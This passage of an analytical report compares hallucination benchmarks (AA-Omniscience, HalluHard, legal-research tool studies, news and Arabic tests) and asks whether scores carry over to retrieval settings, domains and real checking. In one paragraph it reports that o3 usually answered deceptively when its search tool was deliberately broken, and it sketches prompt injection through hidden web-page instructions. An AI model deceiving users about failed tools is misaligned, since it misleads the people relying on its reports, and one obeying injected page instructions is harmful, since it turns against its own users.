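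Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a much lower conditional hallucination rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on AA-Omniscience (48% compared with 88%), but on DDR-Bench, Liu and colleagues found unsupported facts in more of Claude's findings (4.1% compared with 0.9%). Claude also found far more of the facts on the DDR-Bench checklist (48% compared with 25%). A model that draws more conclusions from the data, and brings more outside knowledge to them, may well be both more useful to an analyst and harder to audit.

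Even tests from one company, Artificial Analysis, can define hallucination in incompatible ways. In AA-Omniscience, a hallucination is a wrong answer from memory. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, it is a statement that contradicts the case documents or has no basis in them, and any material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero. The check excludes citations to statutes and case law, so a model could invent a precedent, probably the error lawyers fear most, without adding to its hallucination count.

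## Whether retrieval makes benchmark scores a better or worse guide

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, as does SimpleQA when run without web access. Many deployed systems also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents or web pages and answer from those. ChatGPT, for example, has browsing on by default. However, OpenAI notes that many requests from developers who build on its models use no browsing tools, and a recall test is a fair match for those developers' products.

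Everyone else needs to know whether the models that do best from memory also do best when they can look things up. People who trust general capability expect that those models mostly will, while people who judge a system only in its setting expect the answer to depend on the search tool and the documents.

### How a system with retrieval answers

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's assistant whether her policy covers a burst pipe after the house has stood empty for 40 days. The current policy stops covering burst pipes after a house has been empty for 30 days, so the answer is no. The assistant has to complete five steps to give that answer, and it can fail at any of them.

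1. The model decides whether to search. If it doesn't, it answers from memory, perhaps with the 60-day limit it saw in other insurers' policies.
2. It writes a query. "Burst pipe cover" might find only the general page on water damage, which says nothing about empty houses.
3. The search tool returns a list of documents, and the model or the software around it picks some to open. If the insurer left its 2024 policy in the collection, with a limit of 45 days, the assistant may pick that one.
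4. The model reads what it has opened. Long documents often reach it only as extracts, and it may apply a limit for holiday homes to every home because the heading fell outside the extract.
5. It writes the reply. Having read the right clause correctly, it may still add that she can extend the cover by phone, which no document mentions.

A check that only compares replies with their sources would catch the remark about phoning but miss the error from the 2024 policy, as with the hospital's out-of-date leaflet.

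The search tool can also break, and o3 usually responded deceptively when OpenAI broke the tool on purpose. Web pages also expose the model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page to try to make the model follow them. One of OpenAI's defences is to let the model see only saved copies of web pages once it has used a connector, such as a link to the user's email. This protects private data, but a saved copy may be older than the live page, so the defence could occasionally cause an error of the kind in step 3.

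### Why a test from memory can favour the wrong model

A search can return a source that answers the question, nothing useful, or something incomplete or misleading. The system's overall error rate is the average of its error rates in these three cases, weighted by how often each occurs. The figures below are for two invented models.

| What the search finds | Model A: share of questions | Model A: wrong answers | Model B: share of questions | Model B: wrong answers |
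|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source with the answer | 70% | 3% | 90% | 3% |
| Nothing useful | 20% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Something incomplete or misleading | 10% | 60% | 5% | 60% |

Model A gets 20% of questions wrong when tested from memory and model B gets 40% wrong, but B makes fewer errors with search. A's error rate with search is 0.70 × 3 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.10 × 60, or 12.1%, and B's is 7.7%. B searches better, so it has to answer from memory on only one question in twenty. The memory test measured only how the models behave when a search finds nothing, so a buyer who relied on it would choose A, which makes more errors with search.

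Retrieval could also leave the ranking of models unchanged, or even widen the gaps between them, if the models that recall the most are also the best at writing queries and reading long pages carefully. We can't determine by arithmetic which outcome is more common.

### OpenAI's models with browsing off and on

OpenAI ran the LongFact and FActScore tests on five reasoning models twice, once with a browsing tool and once without. The table shows each model's accuracy on SimpleQA and the share of its claims that contained errors.

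| Model | SimpleQA accuracy, no web | FActScore (biographies), off → on | LongFact objects, off → on | LongFact concepts, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 3.7% → 1.0% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 1.1% → 0.7% |
| o3 | 54% | 24.2% → 5.7% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 5.9% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 37.7% → 5.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 2.3% → 3.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 3.7% → 1.0% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
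| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 7.8% → 2.1% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 0.9% → 0.9% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, presumably because they consist largely of dates, places and job titles that a model has either memorized or not. o4-mini's error rate on biographies fell by a factor of seven. There was less room for improvement on broad concepts, and o4-mini did slightly worse on those with browsing.

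In OpenAI's tests on biographies, o3 had a much lower error rate than o4-mini when neither could browse. With browsing on, o4-mini had a slightly lower rate, although it had answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly as o3. The gap between the best and worst of the five models also shrank, from 34 percentage points to less than five. The error rates without browsing would have greatly overestimated the errors of every model in a product with search, most of all o4-mini's.

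But a model's biography error rate with browsing off did help predict its rate with browsing on. Across the five models, the correlation between the two is about 0.9. The correlation between SimpleQA accuracy and the error rate with browsing on is about 0.2, which means the more accurate models tended to make slightly more errors. So a count of false claims on the same task was a much better guide than accuracy, even though OpenAI made the count with browsing off. This is a small sample from one developer, and most of the 0.9 correlation arises because all three GPT-5 models had lower error rates than both older models, with browsing on or off.

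The choice of task matters too. Without browsing, GPT-4o made errors in only 1.1% of its claims about objects, fewer than gpt-5-thinking. GPT-4o looks much worse on citations. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* reproduces part of a *Nature* article in which a researcher, Asai, says that GPT-5, working offline, fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o. GPT-5 still got 39% wrong. Most AI tools for searching the scientific literature can check citations against academic databases, so an offline citation test evaluates a product that few researchers use.

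### How HalluHard checks sources

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests whether the sources a model cites support what it says, whereas LongFact and FActScore test whether claims are true. HalluHard's 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. One legal question asks whether a court would let a mechanic on trial for assault have a witness repeat his remark that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A programming question asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular job.

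Each conversation has three turns. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far. In the three subjects other than programming, the model being tested must cite every source it relies on.

Software then extracts the claims that have citations, and a judge built on GPT-5-mini checks five from each answer. For each claim, the judge runs up to five rounds of web searches, opening perhaps two web pages and a PDF in each round. A separate program selects the passages closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. Using only those passages, the judge decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. If the passages aren't enough to decide, a model with its own web search checks the claim instead.

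To test the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours marking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on whether the source existed for 97.0% of claims, and on whether it supported the claim for 87.9%. The students agreed with each other for 93.5% and 92.5% of claims respectively. The judge's agreement with the students is respectable, and on the harder question of support it did better than the two other automated judges that Fan and colleagues tried. But ten answers in one subject are little evidence of how well it reads a court judgment. In a long document, the passage that supports a claim may also fall outside the 1,500 words, so the judge could count a sound claim as a hallucination.

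To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations, and all 200 in programming. Each rate for a subject with citations is based on at most 1,500 claims, and each rate for programming is based on 600 responses.

### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. The table gives the share of claims that contained a hallucination or, for programming, the share of whole responses that did.

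| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search greatly reduced both averages. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking was ahead in law, research and medicine, and Opus was ahead in programming. Adding search reversed the order in all four subjects. With search, the gap in law is only 2.6 points, which could easily be chance, but the other three gaps are between 13 and 23 points. A buyer choosing between these two models who tested without search and deployed with it would have made the wrong choice in at least three of the four subjects.

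This is the best evidence so far that the setting can reverse a ranking, but it comes from only two models, too few to tell how often such reversals happen. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and they left out the open-weight models because those models' interfaces had no built-in search.

Search brought no benefit in two areas. GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate went from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal cases, and Opus's went from 25.7% to 29.0% in programming. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce differences of about three points in law and five in programming, so neither result is good evidence that search did harm. Opus's lack of improvement in programming is still odd, since GPT-5.2-thinking made fewer errors with search in all four languages tested. Much of Opus's increase came from Elixir, a less common language,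 where its rate went from 23.3% to 32.0%. Both models used the default search settings of their developers' interfaces, and Opus may seldom have used search when it wrote code.

HalluHard probably overstates how much search improves truthfulness, because its rules require citations even from a model that can't look anything up. Such a model has to recall a paper's title and contents from memory, and a true statement with a wrong reference counts against it. Some of the drop in Opus's hallucination rate, from 60.0% without search to 30.2% with it, therefore comes from better referencing. Few products would require citations from a model without search.

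The same caution applies to the error rates themselves. OpenAI's own tests put GPT-5.2's error rate with browsing below 1%, while HalluHard, which also counts true but badly sourced claims as errors, reports 38.2% for the thinking version. Because published rates differ this much, they are a poor guide to how many replies a deployer needs to check or how many people it needs to check them.

Closed-book accuracy was no better a guide to HalluHard's results without search. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly twice as many SimpleQA questions correctly as Claude Opus 4.5, but their average hallucination rates on HalluHard without search were 61.9% and 60.0%.

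### Real sources that don't support the claim

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often a source was missing or wrongly described and how often it didn't support the claim. The first problem affected 38.6% of Opus's claims without search and 7.0% with it. Even with search, 29.5% of its claims weren't supported by their sources.

These categories overlap because a paper that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the claims with a bad source from all the hallucinated claims leaves those whose source is real but doesn't support them.

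| Model, research questions | Source missing or wrongly described | Real source, claim unsupported | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models. It also halved the share of all claims that misuse a real source for Opus, but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2-thinking. Among GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that cited a real source, the unsupported share fell from about two thirds to about half, but with search far more of its claims cited one. A buyer who only checked whether links opened would conclude that search had nearly solved the problem for both models.

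Part of the explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links their searches returned. A model then has at most the paper's abstract to work from and has to fill in the rest. Claude cited encyclopedia-style pages much more often, while GPT more often cited the papers themselves. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in content failures. If so, Opus's lead comes partly from choosing sources it could read, which is sensible for general questions but less useful to a scientist who needs the original paper.

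### Model size, reasoning effort and later turns

HalluHard's results without search mostly support the view that more capable models state fewer falsehoods. The average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5, all without extended reasoning, and 58.8% for the newer GPT-5.2. Among Anthropic's models, it was 79.5% for Haiku 4.5, 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues describe the improvement with size as consistent across subjects, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 had nearly the same rate on medical guidelines, at 92.7% and 92.8%.

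Reasoning before answering helped OpenAI's models but not DeepSeek's, where the hallucination rate was 76.8% for the reasoning version and 75.8% for the ordinary one. More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every effort level. As the effort increased, both models cited more sources and made more claims, which gave them more chances to make errors.

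The effort setting made more difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers than search did. Its hallucination rate was about ten points lower at high effort without search than at the default medium effort with search. A benchmark result for "GPT-5.2 with search" therefore applies to one combination of settings, and a customer may well use another.

Single-question benchmarks also don't measure how hallucination changes over a conversation. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates increased in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer is conditioned on the whole conversation. They found that GPT-5.2 later repeated 34 of 166 bad references from the first turn, or about 20%, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or about 4%.

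Repetition on that scale can't be the whole explanation, at least for Opus. The follow-up questions may also be harder, since the model that plays the user is instructed to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles. In programming conversations, by contrast, the rates fell from turn to turn. Those conversations began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. An assistant that handles long conversations could therefore do better or worse than its single-question score suggests, depending on how its users' questions tend to develop.

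### When a search finds only part of the answer

A model that abstains readily when tested from memory may not abstain when a search fails. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The questions were worded the same way for both. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to make up details about the obscure ones.

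Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper appears in the training data just enough to prompt a model to guess, while an invented paper does not appear at all. They did not look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

An incomplete document may have a similar effect on a model. Joren and colleagues (2025) use the term "sufficient context" for retrieved material that contains enough to answer the question. They found that when the material was incomplete, models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. In the insurance example, a page on water damage that never mentions empty houses still looks relevant, and it could lead an assistant to answer with a confident "yes" when, with no page at all, it would have said it didn't know.

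This is a problem for the proposal to rank models by tests that penalise wrong guesses, if those tests supply no documents. Such a test measures how reliably a model declines questions it can't answer from memory. With retrieval, the model has to decline questions that its documents don't answer, and a model that does well on the test may not do this well. Penalising wrong guesses would still make sense, but the test would have to include questions whose documents lack the answer.

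For questions about news, a system may also retrieve sources that are complete and relevant but false. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited leading chatbots in August 2025 and found that they no longer refused to answer but repeated more falsehoods than before. Web search may have let them answer questions about recent events that they had previously declined, using sources that included propaganda. The audit alone can't confirm this, because the models and their developers' policies on refusing also changed over the same period. Isolating the effect of search would require asking the same model the same questions with search on and off.

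### Whether better search would settle the matter

One could object that engineers can fix these faults. A developer can enable a model to open PDFs, an insurer can delete its 2024 policy, and a system can check each claim against its source before replying. Fan and colleagues largely agree. They expect more computation and more faithful reading of sources to reduce errors in detailed, cited answers. They consider errors about obscure facts harder to fix, because new obscure facts keep appearing, and they want models to estimate their own uncertainty better and to search when a question requires such a fact.

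The low error rates of gpt-5-thinking with browsing support the optimistic side. Newer versions of both models that Fan and colleagues tested with search have also come out since, so the figures of 30% and 38% are a poor guide to how a system bought today would perform on the same questions.

Better retrieval would make closed-book accuracy an even worse guide to the finished product, because what the model remembers matters less when the system finds and reads the right page more often. Benchmarks that allow search should be more informative, but each result depends on the search tool as well as the model. Fan and colleagues used the web search that OpenAI and Anthropic supply. An insurer that connects the same model to its own policy documents replaces that tool with another one, and no public benchmark has measured how often the new tool misses documents or returns outdated ones.

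## Whether reliability carries over from one domain to another

A hospital has good reason to doubt that an AI system's error rate on legal questions also applies to medicine. The training data may repeat one field's basic facts thousands of times and include another's only once. Correct answers can also depend on time and place, since tax rates change and a tenant's rights vary by country and sometimes by city. Lawyers and doctors give some ordinary words special meanings. The web also has far less text in Arabic than in English.

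All of this could make a model's error rate differ between fields without changing which model is best. People who think general capability predicts reliability expect models to rank in the same order across fields. On AA-Omniscience, the top model varied by subject, but that can happen whenever several models score nearly the same.

### The same models in four fields

HalluHard allows a fairly direct check because the same models answered questions in four fields. Fan and colleagues published hallucination rates for 15 models and settings without web search. The table shows the correlation between the rates in each pair of fields, calculated from those results.

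| | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Research | | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Medical guidelines | | | 0.66 |

A model with a low hallucination rate in one field usually had a low rate in the others, as the general-capability view predicts. This is partly because the 15 models include small ones, such as GPT-5-nano, that did badly in every field. The ranking of the best models varied more between fields. GPT-5.2-thinking beat Gemini 3 Pro by 12 points on legal cases, but the two were level in programming.

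The rates themselves carried over much less well. On average, the 15 models hallucinated in 55% of their claims about legal cases and 88% of their claims about medical guidelines. A forecast of Gemini 3 Pro's medical rate based on its legal rate of 46% would have been off by 40 percentage points.

These correlations come from a single benchmark with one style of conversation. Separate tests, with different instructions and graders, would probably agree less.

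### Legal research tools in 2024

Outsiders have tested finished products more thoroughly in law than in any other field. In 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate the American market for legal research, launched AI assistants that retrieve legal documents before they answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

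Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these products, and a journal published the work in 2025. They registered their 202 questions in advance, so that nobody could suspect them of picking the ones the tools got wrong:

- 80 were general research questions, including problems from bar exam courses.
- 70 depended on place or time. One asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a group of four states, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
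- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a particular opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise about the law.

Lawyers marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or claimed that a source supported a statement when the source did not. Correct answers that cited nothing counted as incomplete, as did refusals.

The last column below is calculated from the others. It leaves out the incomplete answers.

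| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of all questions, but the rates matched only because Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer. It searched a smaller library, made up of guides by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers.

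For comparison, LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions when it answered from memory. Magesh and colleagues had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its rate, so retrieval may reduce hallucination by less than the gap suggests.

With 202 questions, the true rate behind a measured 17% could plausibly be from 12% to 22%. The researchers also chose hard questions and say that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work.

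Questions that depended on place or time produced only slightly more hallucinations than the rest. The causes of hallucination differed more between products. Citing law that did not apply, because it came from the wrong court or had been overruled, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 23% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found relevant documents but misinterpreted them. In one answer, it stated that a court had recognised players' rights to their creations in the game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the defendant had announced.

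### Misgrounded answers

Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it is correct but cites a source that does not support it. Their example is the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning.

LexisNexis could defend its promise of hallucination-free citations by saying that its links open real documents, but that standard doesn't require the documents to be relevant. As the researchers point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet it.

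In law, a tool can also report a source accurately and still give an answer that the source doesn't support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings, among other things. Legal databases keep overruled cases because lawyers need to read them. If an answer summarizes an overruled case faithfully but presents it as current law, Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination, while many computer scientists would call it grounded.

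Misgrounded citations also reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The tracker contains only errors that someone noticed, and invented cases are easier to spot, so misgrounding may well make up more than 42% of all the faulty citations that lawyers file.

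### Legal tests since 2024

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the 2024 test predates the tested products' successors, LexisNexis' Protégé (released in January 2025) and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel (released that August). beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. A single brief can't establish CoCounsel's error rate, and the lawyer may have introduced some of the errors.

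Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, is a larger test that covers specialist tools from smaller companies. Law firms wrote its 200 questions, which are typical of private practice. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product had written them. Three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist tools scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources.

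LLRX's conclusion that about one in five answers contains an error doesn't follow from the accuracy scores. The markers could give partial credit, and an answer could lose marks for being incomplete. An average of 80% could come from many slightly incomplete answers or from a few very poor ones.

The test was probably easier than real research because the questions specified which jurisdiction to search, removing one of the main sources of error. Companies could also withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing.

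Even so, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the laws of more than one jurisdiction. ChatGPT's scores did not drop, but there were only 14 such questions, too few to say that ChatGPT handles them better.

Demir tested newer models on a single step of legal research. The models read an excerpt from a court opinion and chose which of five statements described the ruling in a case the opinion cited. Demir added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 items, and in 1,670 of them replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case. On those 1,670 items, six ordinary language models wrongly picked one of the five statements between 38% and 86% of the time.

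Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate on those items and the highest accuracy of the six on the original task, at 88%, so choosing by accuracy would have picked the right model. But accuracy was not a useful guide to the size of the risk. A lawyer who saw only the 88% might not expect the model to choose a wrong authority in more than a third of cases where the right one was missing. The six were mostly cheaper models on low reasoning settings, and the best models may do better.

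Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious of them, picked a wrong statement in 30% of the items with no right one, but it also rejected the right statement in 26% of the items that had one. Every ordinary model rejected the right statement in fewer than 8% of those items.

Some evidence suggests that improvements in other domains do not carry over to law. Demir reports a finding by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, that the rate of hallucinated legal citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Yet in OpenAI's own counts on general ChatGPT traffic, both GPT-5 models made fewer false claims than GPT-4o. A law firm that upgraded because of those counts might have seen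 no drop in hallucinated citations.

### News

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported on about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to news questions in 18 countries. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers.

The 45% is only an upper limit on the share of answers with a significant factual error, because a significant problem could also be in the sourcing. For example, an assistant might name the right winner of an election but attribute the report to a broadcaster that never carried it.

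In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard ran a smaller test, putting 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The questions drew on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

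Chatbots and search summaries both use language models to write about the news, but their results differ, which is a reason to test the product as well as the subject. The chatbots' result looks much better than the one in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, but the questions and products were different, so the gap does not measure a year's progress.

A news answer can also be misleading when its facts are correct. Jordaan (2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories (*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*). A test that only marks each claim as true or false would not detect these failures.

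### Arabic

In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) tested 17 models without search on 827 questions in Arabic and had people mark the answers. Some questions require obscure local knowledge, such as the Bahraini name for a medium-sized fish of a particular species. Others contain a false premise, such as the question of when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule.

The researchers tested 1,153 questions and kept the 327 on which at least three of the 17 models hallucinated. They then wrote another 500 that targeted the same weaknesses. The rates below are therefore much higher than an ordinary set of Arabic questions would produce. They cover factual hallucinations and are given separately for all questions and for those about Arab culture.

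| Model | All questions | Arab culture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33% | 45% |
| o4-mini | 46% | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 77% |
| Allam (built for Arabic) | 69% | 69% |
| o3 | 80% | 86% |
| Jais (built for Arabic) | 80% | 76% |

The models built for Arabic had high hallucination rates overall. They are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results reflect size more than the value of specialising in a language.

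The rate was 6 to 17 points higher on questions about culture than on the whole set for the 13 general models, while for the four Arabic models the difference ranged from 4 points lower to 5 points higher. We would expect this if the general models had been trained on too little text about Arab culture, although a model that already fails on 80% of questions has less room to get worse.

The models' ranking on HalluScore, which is in Arabic, did not always match their ranking on English-language tests. On SimpleQA, o3 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as o4-mini, but on HalluScore o3 hallucinated far more often. Language may not be the reason, since many of the Arabic questions were also trick questions. Alansari and Luqman did not run the same questions in English, which would help to separate the effect of language from that of trick questions.

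The benchmark also leaves out law, because legal rules vary so much between Arab countries that a question might have no single right answer. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs an answer key, but it excludes questions on which an assistant could easily give a user the law of the wrong country.

### Why the published rates do not form a ranking

It is tempting to line up these results and conclude that AI is safer in law than in news. The tests count different things.

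| Test | What counts against the system | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research tools, 2024 | A false statement, or a source that doesn't support the answer | Answer | 17–33% |
| HalluHard, legal cases with search | A cited source that is missing, wrongly described or doesn't support the claim | Claim | 33–36% |
| EBU and BBC, news | A significant problem with facts or sourcing | Answer | 45% |
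| HalluScore, Arabic | A false answer given with confidence | Answer | 25–85% |

The first two rows show how much the method matters. HalluHard took most of its legal questions from Magesh and colleagues, but the models it tested hallucinated at a higher rate, even though they were released more than a year later and had web search. These models also had to cite every claim and answer follow-up questions, so the higher rate doesn't show that legal AI had got worse.

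Even within one field, the reference material can change the measured hallucination rate. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that reported rates in law depend on how much law the checker's database covers. If a statute is missing from the database, a correct citation to it looks invented.

### Whether the field stands in for rarity

Whether a model gets a fact wrong may depend on how often the fact appeared in its training data, and fields may differ only because some contain more rare facts than others. That would explain much of this evidence. A company could then consider how obscure its users' questions are and ignore their subject.

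The short-answer experiment by Fan and colleagues supports this. Its questions covered obscure and invented papers and artworks, as well as extremely obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science. With obscurity roughly equal across subjects, the researchers saw no clear effect of subject on hallucination. But each category had only 50 questions, so chance alone could produce or hide a difference of up to about 20 points. The experiment did not cover law or medicine.

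On their main benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rates in the three fields with citations ranged from 45% to 86% without search, but only from 29% to 33% with it. Search would be expected to narrow the gaps between fields in this way if they came mainly from what the model could remember. GPT-5.2-thinking still had a gap of 17 points with search, perhaps because it relied more on papers it could not open.

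Reliability also varies with location within a single field. LLRX describes a 2025 study by Curran and colleagues, who gave three models from 2024 the same legal scenarios and changed only the location. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, presumably because the models' training data contained more about California than about New South Wales.

Hallucination does not always increase with rarity, though. The models in that experiment hallucinated less about invented papers than about obscure real ones. An insurer that tests its assistant with questions about nonexistent policies may therefore get a reassuring result, and then find that the assistant invents terms for a real policy sold to a few hundred people.

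Rules that change cause the opposite problem, because the outdated rule may be the one the model has read most often. LLRX describes how o3 applied the Chevron doctrine in a law exam. This well-known doctrine had governed for decades when American courts should defer to government agencies. The Supreme Court had overruled it in June 2024, a month after o3's training data ended.

Rarity does not explain errors in reading either. Demir used a model to replace the case names and citations in 406 of the court excerpts with fictitious ones, so that no model could recognise the cases. Accuracy fell by at most six points. The models could evidently work from the passage even when the case was unfamiliar, yet they often chose a wrong ruling when the right one was missing. For a system that answers from retrieved documents, how often those documents lack the answer may matter more than how obscure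 the subject is.

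## Whether anyone notices the errors

When someone catches an error in time, the only loss is usually the effort of catching it. In the formula for expected harm, discoverability (d) is the chance that someone catches an error in time. Benchmarks don't measure d, because their graders check every answer against an answer key, which customers don't have.

### Two chances multiplied

Someone notices an error only if they check the answer and the check exposes what is wrong with it. Let k be the chance that someone checks a wrong answer in time, and s the chance that the check exposes the error. Then

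d = k × s.

Suppose a law firm drafts briefs with AI. Some drafts cite cases that don't exist, and others are misgrounded, which means they cite real cases that don't support the point. The firm's trainees have time either to look up half of the cited cases to see whether they exist or to read a tenth of them in full. The figures below are invented.

| | Looking cases up | Reading cases in full |
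|---|---|---|
| Share of citations checked (k) | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of exposing an invented case (s) | 98% | 100% |
| Chance of exposing a misgrounded citation (s) | 4% | 80% |
| d for invented cases | 49% | 10% |
| d for misgrounded citations | 2% | 8% |

Looking cases up catches about five times as many invented cases, and reading them catches four times as many misgrounded citations. A firm that relied on lookups would find many errors and might feel safe, but 98% of its misgrounded citations would still reach the court.

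People are more likely to check answers that seem odd, so they can check a larger share of the wrong answers than of all answers. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers may once have looked up an opponent's citations only if they seemed off. That habit works badly against fluent hallucinations, which may not seem off.

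### What makes an error easy or hard to catch

Users can notice some errors without any expertise. If a model writes a program that imports a nonexistent package, one of the failures that HalluHard counts, the program will fail when someone runs that line. Errors are easier to miss when the program still runs normally, as it would if it calculated interest over the wrong number of days, or when the wrong answer looks reasonable. A patient may find a dose of 50 mg as plausible as one of 5 mg.

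Expertise usually raises s. A pharmacist may recognise a tenfold overdose without looking anything up. But people often consult an assistant about things they don't know, so to check an answer they have to find and understand a source, which takes time they may not have.

People may also skip checks they could make. Legg, McNamara and Alimardani, in *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, examine why lawyers and people without lawyers file false citations. They point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to "verification drift", in which people become less careful about checking.

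Linking to a source should make readers more likely to check an answer, because they don't have to find the source themselves. But a citation can also reassure readers who never open it, since an answer with a court's name and a page number looks as though someone has already done the research.

A confident tone gives users no reason to check an answer, but expressing doubt helps only if the assistant does it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an assistant gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and marks 100 as uncertain, and its users check only those. If 35 of the errors are among the marked answers, k is 70%. If the assistant marks answers at random, only about five of the errors will be among them, and k is about 10%. A standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes appears beside every answer, so it doesn't tell users which ones to check.

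### How much work a full check takes

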